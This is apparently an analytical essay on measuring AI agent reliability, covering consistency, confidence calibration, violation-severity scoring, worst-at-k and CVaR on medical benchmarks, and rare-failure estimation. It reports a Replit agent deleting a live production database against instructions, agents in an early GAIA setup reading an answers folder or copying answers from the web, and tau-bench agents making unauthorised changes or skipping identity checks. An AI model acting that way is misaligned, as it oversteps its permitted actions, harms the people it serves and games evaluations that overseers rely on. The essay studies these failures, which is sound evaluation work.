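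The GAIA results fit well with the explanation that an agent can score high on consistency because it fails most tasks. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash both have an outcome consistency of 0.84, but their accuracies are 12.9% and 79.2%. An agent with 12.9% accuracy could not score below about 0.55 however its successes were spread across tasks, whereas an agent with 50% accuracy could score zero.

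The newest tau-bench results seem to use three runs per task instead of the five specified in the paper. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google lists accuracies of 82.1%, 80.8%, 71.8% and 59.0%, which match 64, 63, 56 and 46 successes in 78 runs, or three runs of 26 tasks. Five runs of 26 tasks cannot give 59.0%. The figures for the other three models, from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.5* and *GPT-5.2* pages, also fit 78 runs. With three runs per task, the published accuracy and consistency leave only a few possible task counts. The consistency figures for Google's models come from subtracting their GAIA results from their averages over both benchmarks.

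| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Solved in all 3 runs | Mixed results | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.79 | 18–19 | 6 | 1–2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.86 | 19 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.66 | 12–15 | 10 | 1–4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 0.73 | 10–12 | 8 | 6–8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 18–19 | 5 | 2–3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.79 | 12–13 | 6 | 7–8 |
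| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 1–3 | 7 | 16–18 |

Claude 3 Haiku got the same result in all three runs on 19 tasks and failed at least 16 of them. GPT-5.5 got the same result in all three runs on 21 tasks and solved at least 18 of them. An airline could use GPT-5.5 but not Claude 3 Haiku, yet their consistency scores differ by only 0.07.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash are the fairest pair to compare because they come from the same generation. Flash has the higher consistency score on tau-bench, but it failed at least six tasks in every run, while Pro failed at most four in every run. The number of tasks solved in every run was at least as high for Pro as for Flash, and probably higher. On GAIA, both scored 0.73 for consistency. Gemini 3.5 Flash also scores higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro for consistency on tau-bench, but it is the newer model, and the number of tasks solved in every run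 was almost the same for both. In each pair, the tau-bench consistency gap amounts to two tasks out of 26, which is too few to support any conclusion about model size.

A direct test in the study also counts against the idea that larger models vary more because they know more routes. If that were so, small models should have the most repeatable steps. The researchers compared an agent's steps across runs by how often it used each type of action and by the order of the actions. Agents generally used similar actions but in a different order. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, had the least repeatable steps of all 15 agents on both measures, and it failed even though it took a different route each time. In both Google pairs, the Pro model's steps were more repeatable than the Flash model's.

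Random sampling may also explain some of the extra variation in the larger Pro models. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero for ordinary models but left reasoning models at their default settings, which they could not adjust. They class Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro as reasoning models and the Flash models as efficient ones.

Some large models may still be less consistent than their accuracy would suggest. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 solved 62.8% of runs with a consistency of 0.60, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 52.5% with a consistency of 0.73. But GPT-5.2's consistency on GAIA was similar, at 0.58, and both OpenAI models were much more consistent on tau-bench. This looks more like a problem with how OpenAI's models work in the GAIA setup than an effect of size.

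For each benchmark, the study used only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and returns the results, and another scaffold could give a different ranking. The first GAIA scaffold failed on every spreadsheet task because of missing software, and the formula would count those repeated failures as perfect consistency. It also gave agents access to a folder containing the correct answers, and some agents went straight to copies of the answers on the web. The researchers fixed these faults for the final version.

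The finding about size is therefore weak. Pinhanez and colleagues found that larger models answered multiple-choice questions more consistently than small ones, even where accuracy was similar. The Princeton results don't settle whether this also holds for agents.

### Asking the agent whether it succeeded

A failure does less harm if the agent flags it. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They calculated how often a randomly chosen success had received a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 means the ratings distinguish successes from failures no better than chance.

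On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash was slightly more accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its confidence was much less useful for finding its mistakes (0.57 versus 0.72). The older Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same on this measure (0.77 and 0.75), so this is not a general weakness of smaller variants.

For most of the agents on tau-bench, discarding the low-confidence runs worked no better than discarding runs at random. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.41, meaning it tended to be more confident when it had failed. GPT-5.5 scored 0.72, but it failed only 16 of its 78 runs, so the score is imprecise. A company that sent only the low-confidence cases to human staff would have missed many of the failures.

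### Scoring how bad a violation is

For the safety score, GPT-4o read the full record of each run and looked for broken rules. On tau-bench these included making changes the customer had not authorised, charging or refunding the wrong amount, skipping identity checks and letting a customer talk the agent out of the airline's policy. Each violation received a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to its severity, and only the worst violation in a run counted. The score is

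safety = 1 − (chance of a violation × mean severity of the violations)

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall reliability score because violations are a tail risk. They give the example of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. Averaging its safety with its consistency and robustness would hide the danger.

Reporting safety separately solves only part of the problem, because the safety score is itself an average. The agent in their example would get 0.99. Or take two agents, one that commits a minor violation (weight 0.25) in 10% of runs and one that commits a violation of the worst kind (weight 1) in 2.5% of runs:

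1 − 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.975

1 − 0.025 × 1 = 0.975

Over 1,000 customers, the first agent makes 100 small mistakes and the second makes 25 severe ones. CVaR, here the mean severity over the worst 2.5% of runs, would distinguish them because it is 0.25 for the first agent and 1 for the second. Reporting the share of runs with a violation of weight 1 would also distinguish them.

A small refund error has a weight of 0.25 and a deleted database has a weight of 1, so four such refund errors count as much as one deletion. Few companies would consider these equally bad. Aviation is far stricter about catastrophic failures, with a target of one in a billion flight hours.

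Real agents show the same trade-off between frequency and severity. In the earlier results on Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page, one agent broke rules in 8% of runs with a mean severity of 0.70, and another in 14% of runs with a mean severity of 0.50. The first agent got the higher safety score, 0.95 against 0.93, even though its violations were worse on average. A buyer who mostly fears an irreversible mistake might well choose the second.

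### Which rules the agents broke

Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations across all models. The newest models broke rules far less often than older ones, and Rabanser and colleagues describe high-severity violations by the best agents as rare.

The rate of the most severe violations, those with a weight of 1, can be estimated from the published averages. GPT-5.5 broke rules in 5 of 78 tau-bench runs, with a mean severity of 0.60. Since each violation has a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, one or two of the five must have had a weight of 1. GPT-5.2 broke rules in four runs, and again one or two must have had a weight of 1. For each model, that is between 1% and 3% of runs, which is low for a test but not for an airline that serves thousands of customers a day. Claude 3 Haiku broke rules in 50 runs, of which 20 to 30 had a weight of 1.

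These counts depend on GPT-4o's judgement, and the researchers list the lack of human checking as a limitation of the study. If GPT-4o misclassified one conversation, GPT-5.5's violation rate would change by a fifth.

Google's Pro and Flash models offer another comparison of full and smaller variants. The dashboard's averages imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro broke rules in about 12% of its tau-bench runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in about 14%, a difference of perhaps one run. Their mean severities were roughly 0.66 and 0.72. Gemini 3.5 Flash had about two violating runs, both of the lowest weight, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had four or five, with a mean severity of about 0.5. The newer Flash model therefore had fewer and less severe violations than the Pro model, although it had the advantage of coming out three months later. These results don't suggest that a smaller variant's violations are much more severe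 than those of a full model from the same period.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs software, deleted a company's live production database, according to press reports that Rabanser and colleagues cite. The agent did this despite instructions that forbade it and during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. Replit's chief executive apologised.

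Rabanser and colleagues argue that their tests could have identified the weakness before release. They say that scoring severity would have drawn attention to irreversible actions, and that rewording the instruction not to delete the database would have shown whether the agent still obeyed it.

That is too optimistic unless the agent disobeyed often. If it deleted a database once in 1,000 runs, there would be a 12% chance of seeing a deletion in five runs of each of 26 tasks. The researchers did not test Replit's agent, and nobody has published how many times it had worked on live databases without deleting them. One incident shows that a failure this severe can happen, but not how often, or whether the agent would have done the same thing again from the same starting point.

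### Is reliability separate from capability?

One objection to the study is that models will become reliable as their accuracy improves. A model with 100% accuracy is perfectly consistent, and it can be justifiably certain of every answer. If models keep improving, a separate science of reliability may have little left to measure.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only at 100% accuracy. Today's agents are far from perfect, and as they improve, researchers write harder tests. Below 100%, two agents with the same accuracy can differ as much as Model A and Model B in the opening example.

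The corrected data support the objection more than the paper does. Across the 15 agents on the dashboard, the correlation between accuracy and the overall reliability score is about 0.92. The six most accurate agents are also the six most reliable.

Some of that correlation is built into the measures. Predictability varies far more between agents than consistency or robustness does, so it accounts for most of the differences in the overall score. The researchers measure it with the Brier score, which here is 1 minus the average squared gap between an agent's confidence and its result. An agent that always claims to be 100% confident therefore gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy. Many of the agents were badly overconfident, so their predictability rose as their accuracy did. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write in *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, that they designed the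 metrics so that higher accuracy would not automatically raise reliability, but the predictability metric does not achieve this.

Outcome consistency follows accuracy much less closely, with a correlation of about 0.43. The averages over both benchmarks show a nonlinear relationship.

| Average accuracy | Number of agents | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 74% to 80% | 4 | 0.81 to 0.87 |
| 46% to 72% | 7 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
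| 27% to 45% | 3 | 0.68 to 0.70 |
| 17% | 1 | 0.80 |

The formula should produce a U-shape like this, because (2p − 1)² is high when p is near 0 or 1 and zero when p is 0.5. Consistency tends to fall as agents improve from very low accuracy to about 50%, and it recovers only after that. Much of the progress between 2024 and 2026 was in the range where higher accuracy raises the consistency score only a little or even lowers it, so part of the reported lag in reliability comes from the scale itself. The four best agents have now passed the dip, and each has higher outcome consistency than any agent in the two middle groups.

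The middle of the table also contains the best evidence for the researchers' position. Three agents have average accuracies between 49% and 53%, but their outcome consistency is 0.55, 0.67 and 0.73. A buyer who compared only accuracy would see little difference between them. With only 26 airline tasks and 165 GAIA tasks, some of this spread is noise, but noise alone probably doesn't explain a gap of 0.18.

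In their post, Rabanser and colleagues estimate that an agent would need to be 99.9% to 99.999% accurate before reliability stopped mattering in unsupervised, high-stakes work. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course to get there. They expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%, so they don't trust a linear extrapolation of their own results, which would reach perfect reliability in about three years.

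The evidence on run-to-run variance increasingly supports the objection. GPT-6.2 Astra had almost no such variance left on Humanity's First Exam. That test consists of single questions, which are easier to handle consistently than a long conversation with an airline customer, but variance is also falling among the four best agents.

The objection doesn't hold for severity, because higher accuracy reduces the number of failures without determining how bad the remaining ones are. An agent that handles 10,000 requests a day at 99.9% accuracy still fails ten times a day, and its accuracy is the same whether those ten customers got a clumsy email or lost their bookings.

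## Medical answers: scoring the worst of several replies

Unlike accuracy, graded scores partly show how bad a failure is. If one reply to a patient scores 0.9 and another scores 0.1, a tester can estimate how low the score will go when a patient gets an unlucky reply. Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a measure of this, worst-at-k, in 2025 as part of HealthBench, a test built from 5,000 health conversations. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop HealthBench. Physicians wrote its rubrics, which list the points that a good reply should include or avoid.

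### Calculating worst-at-k

To estimate worst-at-k, the expected lowest score among k replies, a tester who has n scored replies to a question could take every possible group of k, note the lowest score in each group and average the results. A formula gives the same answer more quickly. With the scores sorted from lowest to highest as s(1), s(2) and so on up to s(n),

worst-at-k = [C(n−1, k−1) × s(1) + C(n−2, k−1) × s(2) + … + C(k−1, k−1) × s(n−k+1)] / C(n, k)

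where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Each score counts once for every group in which it is the lowest. The figure for a whole test is the average over its questions. Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026), in *CausalDS*, give the same formula for penalties, where the highest number is the worst.

Suppose a model's four replies to one question score 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, for a mean of 0.675. There are six possible pairs. The 0.1 is the lowest in three of them, the 0.8 in two, and a 0.9 in one, so

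worst-at-2 = (3 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.9) / 6 ≈ 0.47

Worst-at-3 is 0.275 and worst-at-4 is 0.1. Four replies form only one group of four, so worst-at-4 depends entirely on a single reply. Estimates are noisiest when k equals n.

When every score is 0 or 1, worst-at-k is the same as pass^k. *CARM* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, uses it this way for competition mathematics, with 16 answers to each problem. The score of one version of a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 70.4% to 44.4% as k rose to 16. However, *CARM* draws its groups with replacement, so the same answer can appear in a group twice, which makes a model look more consistent. On the four scores above, this method would give a worst-at-2 of 0.52 instead of 0.47. If 15 of 16 answers are right, worst-at-16 is 0 without replacement and 0.36 with it. Figures from different studies are therefore comparable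 only if the groups were drawn in the same way.

### HealthBench's results

When the HealthBench researchers asked a model the same question 16 times, its worst score could be a third below its average, according to TechRound. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI saw major improvements in its then-newest models but said work remained. These results are from spring 2025, and OpenAI has since released several generations of models.

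A drop of a third can come from ordinary variation between replies or from a few disastrous replies among many good ones, and worst-at-16 alone can't distinguish the two. For a model that averages 0.60, the drop means a worst score of 0.40. If the model's scores on a question follow a bell curve, the lowest of 16 will on average be about 1.8 standard deviations below the mean, so a standard deviation of 0.11 would be enough to produce the whole drop.

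A later OpenAI chart compares full and smaller models on HealthBench, but only by their average scores. It also covers two subsets: Hard, which contains the most challenging conversations, and Consensus, which at least two physicians validated.

| Model | All of HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% | 92.8% |
| o4-mini | 50.1% | 17.5% | 91.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 57.6% | 30.0% | 90.0% |
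| gpt-oss-20b | 42.5% | 10.8% | 82.6% |

The last two are models that OpenAI lets anyone download, and their names give their approximate size in billions of parameters. Both smaller models score at least 9 points below their larger relatives on the full test. On Consensus, o4-mini scores only one point below o3, while gpt-oss-20b scores more than seven points below its larger relative. o4-mini seems to miss mostly the finer points of a good answer, while gpt-oss-20b seems to also miss more of the points that physicians agree on. The overall scores don't show this difference. The chart doesn't show whether the worst of several replies is also worse for either smaller model.

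### Ten answers to each of 60 cases

*A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, July 2025) applied worst-at-k to a Chinese clinical test. It seems to be the latest medical evaluation to use the measure on repeated answers to unchanged questions. The full test has 2,069 questions and 30 criteria, such as whether the model warns about a fatal drug interaction. The repeat test used two randomly chosen cases for each criterion, and each of six models answered every case ten times at temperature 1.0.

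The averages in the table are unweighted means of the published scores for the 30 criteria on the full test. The last column gives the paper's description of each model's worst-at-k curve on the 60 cases.

| Model | Average score | Worst-at-k |
|---|---|---|
| MedGPT | 0.88 | Down by about a third at k = 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.76 | About 0.4 at k = 10 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.72 | Levels off at about 0.4 from k = 5 |
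| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.50 | Down by two-thirds at k = 10 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.50 | Down by two-thirds at k = 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.17 | Below 0.1 at k = 10 |

MedGPT did best on both measures, but its maker, the Beijing company Medlinker, employs nine of the paper's authors, including the first. Medlinker staff helped run the tests, analyse the results and draft the paper, in which they declare their employment. Their involvement is a good reason to wait for an independent repeat before relying on MedGPT's lead, though it doesn't prove the result wrong.

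The models with lower averages also lost a larger share of their scores. This is partly because the test scores at least eight of the 30 criteria as all or nothing, and on those, worst-at-k falls faster for a less accurate model, as pass^k does. The steeper falls for Gemini and Qwen3 therefore don't show that these models are unusually erratic. Claude's scores are so low, including 0.00 on one criterion and 0.01 on two others, that a technical fault such as cut-off answers seems at least as likely as poor medical knowledge.

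The grading is another weakness. DeepSeek R1 graded every answer, including its own. Its agreement with cancer specialists on 411 rubric points was 0.60, on a measure where guessing would score about 0.5. The specialists averaged 0.625 against one another, so neither score was far above guessing.

Grading errors lower worst-at-k scores more than they lower averages. If a grader wrongly fails 5% of good answers, a perfect model's average falls to 95%. Its worst-at-10 score falls to 60%, because ten good answers have a 40% chance of including at least one that the grader fails. Part of the drop in every model's curve could come from grading errors.

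None of the six models was a smaller variant of another, so the study can't show whether small models' worst replies are worse. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a newer test of medical reasoning from patient records, also runs each case several times, but marks each verdict as right or wrong. It reports pass^k, the share of cases where every run is right, and the share where every run gives the same verdict. The difference between them is the share of cases where the model gives the same wrong verdict every time.

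### What a low score says about harm

Wang and colleagues illustrate their graded marking with a question about drugs for a patient with kidney disease, which has three rubric points worth 5, 4 and 3. A reply that recognises only the main reason to avoid a drug earns 5 out of 12, or 0.42. A reply that misses this danger but gets both lesser points right earns 7 out of 12, or 0.58. The second reply scores higher but could easily do more harm. A low rubric score shows that a reply left out or got wrong much of what the rubric covers, which may or may not endanger the patient.

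Doctors asked directly whether a reply is harmful may give inconsistent verdicts. In *Evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for supporting real-world information needs in healthcare* (2023), twelve physicians judged answers to 66 clinical questions. No answer was called harmful by a majority, and the physicians agreed little about which ones were harmful. Their kappa was 0.09, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa tends to be low when nearly every verdict is "no", so the figure may exaggerate the disagreement.

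In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had doctors rate possible actions instead of whole replies, before marking any model's answers. The 100 cases were based on real questions that family doctors and other generalists had sent to specialists. For each case, the team listed the tests, drugs, referrals and advice that a reply might plausibly recommend, 4,249 actions in all. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9, where 1 means that taking it could cause severe harm and 9 means that leaving it out could. An error counted as severe only if all three rated it so.

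The 2026 version of the study focuses on 20 general models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. Between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases had a potentially severe error, depending on the model, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which a doctor may find harder to notice than a dangerous recommendation because the plan can still look plausible.

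The researchers also scored a reply that recommends nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Every model did better, but the worst did only slightly better. If about 80% of the worst model's severe errors were omissions too, it left out something vital in roughly half of the cases where doing nothing would have been dangerous.

In one example of a harmful recommendation, a patient with advanced skin cancer had a serious reaction after an infusion of the drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and consulting her cancer doctor and an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with a slower infusion and preventive drugs, while warning of a high risk of a worse reaction. Both replies are fluent and organised, and a reader without medical training would have trouble telling which was unsafe.

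The percentages are not rates of injury to patients. Wu and colleagues found that their automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the reply implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned advice or follow-up that a doctor might have given anyway. Also, the model's plan can harm a patient only if somebody follows it.

Wu and colleagues count a severe error as 24 times as bad as a mild one in their overall score. They chose 24 because it kept the ranking of models stable, not because doctors judged it the right ratio. The Princeton agent study used a ratio of four to one.

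The study also suggests that failures are at least partly systematic rather than random. The researchers wrote ten altered versions of each case, with changes that shouldn't affect the right advice, such as adding an irrelevant illness to the patient's history. Between 50% and 85% of the variance in results was between cases rather than between versions of the same case. A model that did badly on one version therefore tended to do badly on the others, much like Model B with its five bad questions.

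### CVaR, the minimum and thresholds

CVaR, a measure from finance, is the average score of the lowest-scoring runs, taken as a fixed share of all runs. The table shows CVaR and the other measures for the four replies from the earlier example, and for the same replies with the lowest score raised from 0.1 to 0.4.

| Measure | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.675 | 0.75 |
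| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Worst-at-2 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| CVaR (worst half) | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| CVaR (worst quarter) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Share scoring at least 0.9 | 50% | 50% |
| Share scoring at least 0.5 | 75% | 75% |

The threshold measures don't change, because they ignore how far below the threshold a reply falls. This is a weakness if 0.4 means an incomplete answer and 0.1 means a dangerous one. But thresholds are easy to explain and suit cases where a clear line separates acceptable from unacceptable replies.

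*ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test based on real patients' questions, shows how useful a threshold can be. Claude Haiku and GPT-4o had almost the same mean score (54.4 and 53.4 out of 100), but Haiku gave more fully correct answers (28.1% against 18.6%) and more wrong ones (19.2% against 11.7%). GPT-4o gave more partly correct answers. A patient who mainly wants to avoid wrong answers would be better off with GPT-4o, despite its slightly lower mean.

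Worst-at-2 and CVaR over the worst half give similar results here because they weight the scores similarly. With the four replies ordered from lowest score to highest, worst-at-2 gives them weights of 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0, and CVaR gives them 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0. With many replies, worst-at-10 puts about 65% of its weight on the worst tenth and spreads the rest over better replies, while CVaR at 10% puts all its weight on the worst tenth.

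Worst-at-k usually compares replies to the same question and then averages over questions, so every question counts equally. But researchers often calculate CVaR over all the runs of a test together, so the worst runs may all come from one difficult question. A low CVaR can then reflect a systematic failure on that question more than unlucky runs across the test.

### An agent benchmark that reports the tail

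*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, September 2026) used the minimum, CVaR and thresholds to compare eight models as agents. Each agent has to fetch every page of trade records from a simulated data service, clean the records and submit them. The service sometimes returns errors, duplicates or misleading totals. Each model did five tasks ten times, with different data each time, so the scores vary with the data as well as from run to run. A score of 1 means the agent submitted every correct record and no others.

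The researchers had to repair the test before any measure of the tail could be useful. The original software made all the important decisions for the model, so a simple script with no language model scored 96.8, almost the same as Kimi and Claude at 97.5. The original marking also gave invented records the same score as correct ones.

On the repaired test, GPT-5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 looked equally good by their means, but not by the other measures.

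| Measure | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.930 | 0.924 |
| CVaR (worst 20% of runs) | 0.720 | 0.799 |
| Minimum of 50 runs | 0.00 | 0.787 |
| Share of runs scoring at least 0.9 | 72% | 60% |

GPT-5 did very well more often than Haiku 4.5, which never did very badly. Users who can't check every result might therefore prefer Haiku, while those who do might prefer GPT-5. This is the opposite of the usual worry that smaller variants fail badly more often, but the two models come from different companies, and the test doesn't include a larger Claude model of the same generation as Haiku 4.5.

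The published figures imply that a single run caused the whole CVaR gap. GPT-5's ten worst runs averaged 0.720, and all of them scored below 0.9. If two had scored zero, the other eight would have had to average 0.9, so only one can have scored zero. The remaining nine averaged 0.80, the same as Haiku's ten worst. Even if Haiku also failed completely in one run out of fifty on average, a set of fifty runs would have a 36% chance of containing no such failure, so the results are weak evidence that Haiku has the safer tail.

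GPT-4o's failures were far more common and had a clear cause. It ranked fifth by mean score, at 0.805, but some of its runs scored zero. In 30 runs of one task, which involved removing duplicates, it succeeded 14 times. The runs differed in how GPT-4o handled a mistaken request for page 0, an off-by-one error. It changed the page number at some point in all 14 successful runs and in none of the 16 failures. The record of an agent's actions can show a simple cause for a failure that looks random in the scores, and a developer might be able to fix it with one line of instructions.

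A few bad runs can affect the mean even more when the score has no lower limit. *CausalDS* tests whether agents can work out cause and effect from data, and some questions ask for a range that should contain the true value. The penalty grows without limit the further the range misses. GPT-6 Astra answered 59 of these questions three times each on the harder exam, with an average penalty of 41.8. Its best answer to each question averaged 1.5 and its worst averaged 121, so the worst answers accounted for 97% of the total penalty. Astra also had the highest pass rate of the twelve models on the same exam's right-or-wrong questions. Leban and colleagues cap each range penalty at 10 to stop such answers from deciding the ranking, but the cap also hides how bad the worst ones were.

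### Why the minimum keeps falling

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues describe the minimum as an estimate of the lowest performance a user would see in practice. But the minimum depends on the number of runs as well as on the model, because adding a run sometimes lowers it and never raises it.

Suppose a model scores 0.9 on 99% of its runs and 0 on the other 1%. The table gives the average result testers would get from different numbers of runs.

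| Number of runs | Minimum | Worst-at-10 | CVaR (worst 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

The model is the same in every row, but a company that tests it 500 times will almost certainly report a minimum of 0, while one that tests it ten times will usually report 0.9. Comparing minimums is fair only if every model has the same number of runs. With more runs, worst-at-10 and CVaR stay the same on average and the estimates become more precise. They are still poor at revealing this failure, since a CVaR of 0.86 looks harmless. CVaR over the worst 1% would be 0, but estimating it would take hundreds of runs.

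The same effect complicates a finding in *First, do NOHARM*. Wu and colleagues plot each model's worst score against the number of altered versions of a case. This resembles worst-at-k, except that the details of the case change between replies. They report that performance declined for every model and conclude that irrelevant details can still mislead the models. But the worst score would also decline if a model answered the unaltered case repeatedly, as long as its replies varied in quality. Comparing the curves with repeated answers to unaltered cases would show how much of the decline the details caused.

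## School arithmetic at 99.9% accuracy: estimating very rare failures

Measuring a failure that happens on one run in a hundred takes hundreds of runs, and a business with many customers may need to rule out failures a thousand times rarer. Engineers often express such targets in nines, so 99.9% reliability is three nines and 99.999% is five nines. At 10,000 requests a day, a system with five nines fails once every ten days on average.

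### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose a model answers n questions without a mistake. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in 3/n appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, use the exact formula to plan small drug trials, where researchers may see no side effects only because they have treated so few people. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes 3/n as the rule that drug regulators expect companies to use when a side effect never appeared in a trial.

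| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 130 | 2.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

ReasonBench uses 30 repeats, and the Princeton study ran each of its 26 airline tasks five times, for a total of 130 runs. Showing that a model is 99.999% accurate takes about 300,000 runs without a failure. The rule also assumes that the runs are independent and that the tester drew the questions at random from those the model will face. Asking one question 300,000 times bounds the failure rate for that question only.

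When some runs fail, testers can use the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval. For x failures in n runs, its lower limit is the failure rate that gives a 2.5% chance of x or more failures, and its upper limit is the rate that gives a 2.5% chance of x or fewer. GPT-5 scored zero on one of its fifty runs with the trade records, which gives an interval from 0.05% to 10.6%. The textbook formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would put the lower limit below zero. If no runs had failed, it would give an interval of zero width.

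Estimating a rare failure rate precisely takes far more runs than putting a ceiling on it. The relative error of an estimate, meaning its standard error divided by the true rate, is

relative error = √((1 − p) / (np)) ≈ 1 / √(expected number of failures)

Estimating a failure rate with a relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures. If the rate is one in 100,000, that means ten million runs. At the 27 cents per run that GPT-5 cost in the physics test, they would cost $2.7 million, and comparing two models would cost more. Estimating a one-in-a-million probability to within 1% takes ten billion samples (Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, 2013, *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*).

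### Nine word problems in about 100,000 versions each

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, published in May 2026, Kim, Gu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described a method that takes less computation. They turned nine problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, into templates with slots for names, objects and numbers, and generated about 100,000 versions of each.

In one template, a person sees a dolphin, whale or shark with several remoras (fish that cling to larger animals) attached. The model must calculate the remoras' combined length as a percentage of the animal's length. Ten names, three animals and 3,000 combinations of numbers give 90,000 versions. Some are unrealistic, such as a dolphin 1,276 feet long, but the arithmetic is simple and a formula gives the correct answer to every version.

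Kim and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort. For each version, they stored 16 answers from Qwen, 32 from Gemini and 40 from gpt-oss. They drew between 4 and 24 of these answers at random and took a majority vote. They counted a wrong or tied vote as a failure, so the failure rates are for majority votes, not single runs.

The failure rates at three nines (99.9%) and five nines (99.999%) of accuracy differ by two orders of magnitude, not one as the researchers state. In their own example, a million queries produce 1,000 failures at three nines and 10 at five nines.

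### Most failures share one number

In the examples Kim and colleagues highlight, a single value in a slot accounts for more than four-fifths of a model's failures, which are therefore far from evenly spread across the slot's values.

| Model | Problem | Value | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mixing sugar and water | One part water | 86% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Counting coloured juggling balls | 2/7 of the balls are blue | 82% |
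| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Harvesting fruit | 35 units of land | 81% |

The fraction 2/7 was one of 31 that could appear in its place in the question, so it would have accounted for about 3% of the failures if they had been spread evenly. gpt-oss failed on questions with 2/7 about 140 times as often as on the others. When asked for 2/7 of 84 golf balls, it divided 84 by 7 but did not multiply by 2, and answered 12.

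Gemini's failures were even more concentrated than the 81% figure shows. Kim and colleagues also publish how far the failures in each slot depart from an even spread. With votes of 16, those figures imply that at least 97% of Gemini's failures on the fruit problem came from one multiplication, 35 × 43. Gemini often wrote 1,495 instead of 1,505. Only one version in 540 contains this multiplication, and the vote was wrong on about half of those versions. Gemini therefore behaves like Model B on this problem.

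The wording of the sugar problem may have caused some of Qwen's errors. One version gives a ratio of 15 teaspoons of sugar to 1 cup of water and a total of "736 teaspoons of sugar and cups of water". The expected answer, 690, requires adding teaspoons to cups without converting. Qwen often tried to convert, which is reasonable given such an odd question, but it used 16 teaspoons to a cup instead of 48 and answered 360.

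### Reweighting a biased sample

If failures cluster, a tester can find more of them by asking more questions of the kind that causes trouble. Counting those failures directly would make the model look far worse than it is, so each one has to count for less. This technique is called importance sampling. If P is the ordinary chance of drawing a question and Q is its chance in the biased sample, then

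estimated failure rate = (1/N) × the sum of P/Q over the failed questions

where N is the number of questions in the sample. The estimate is right on average as long as every question that could fail has some chance of selection.

Suppose 1% of questions contain the fraction 2/7, and a model fails on 10% of those and no others. Its true failure rate is 0.1%. An ordinary sample of 1,000 questions would contain one failure on average. A tester instead draws half the sample from the questions with 2/7.

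| | Ordinary share | Share of sample | Weight (P/Q) | Expected failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With 2/7 | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 50 | 1 |
| Without 2/7 | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 0 | 0 |

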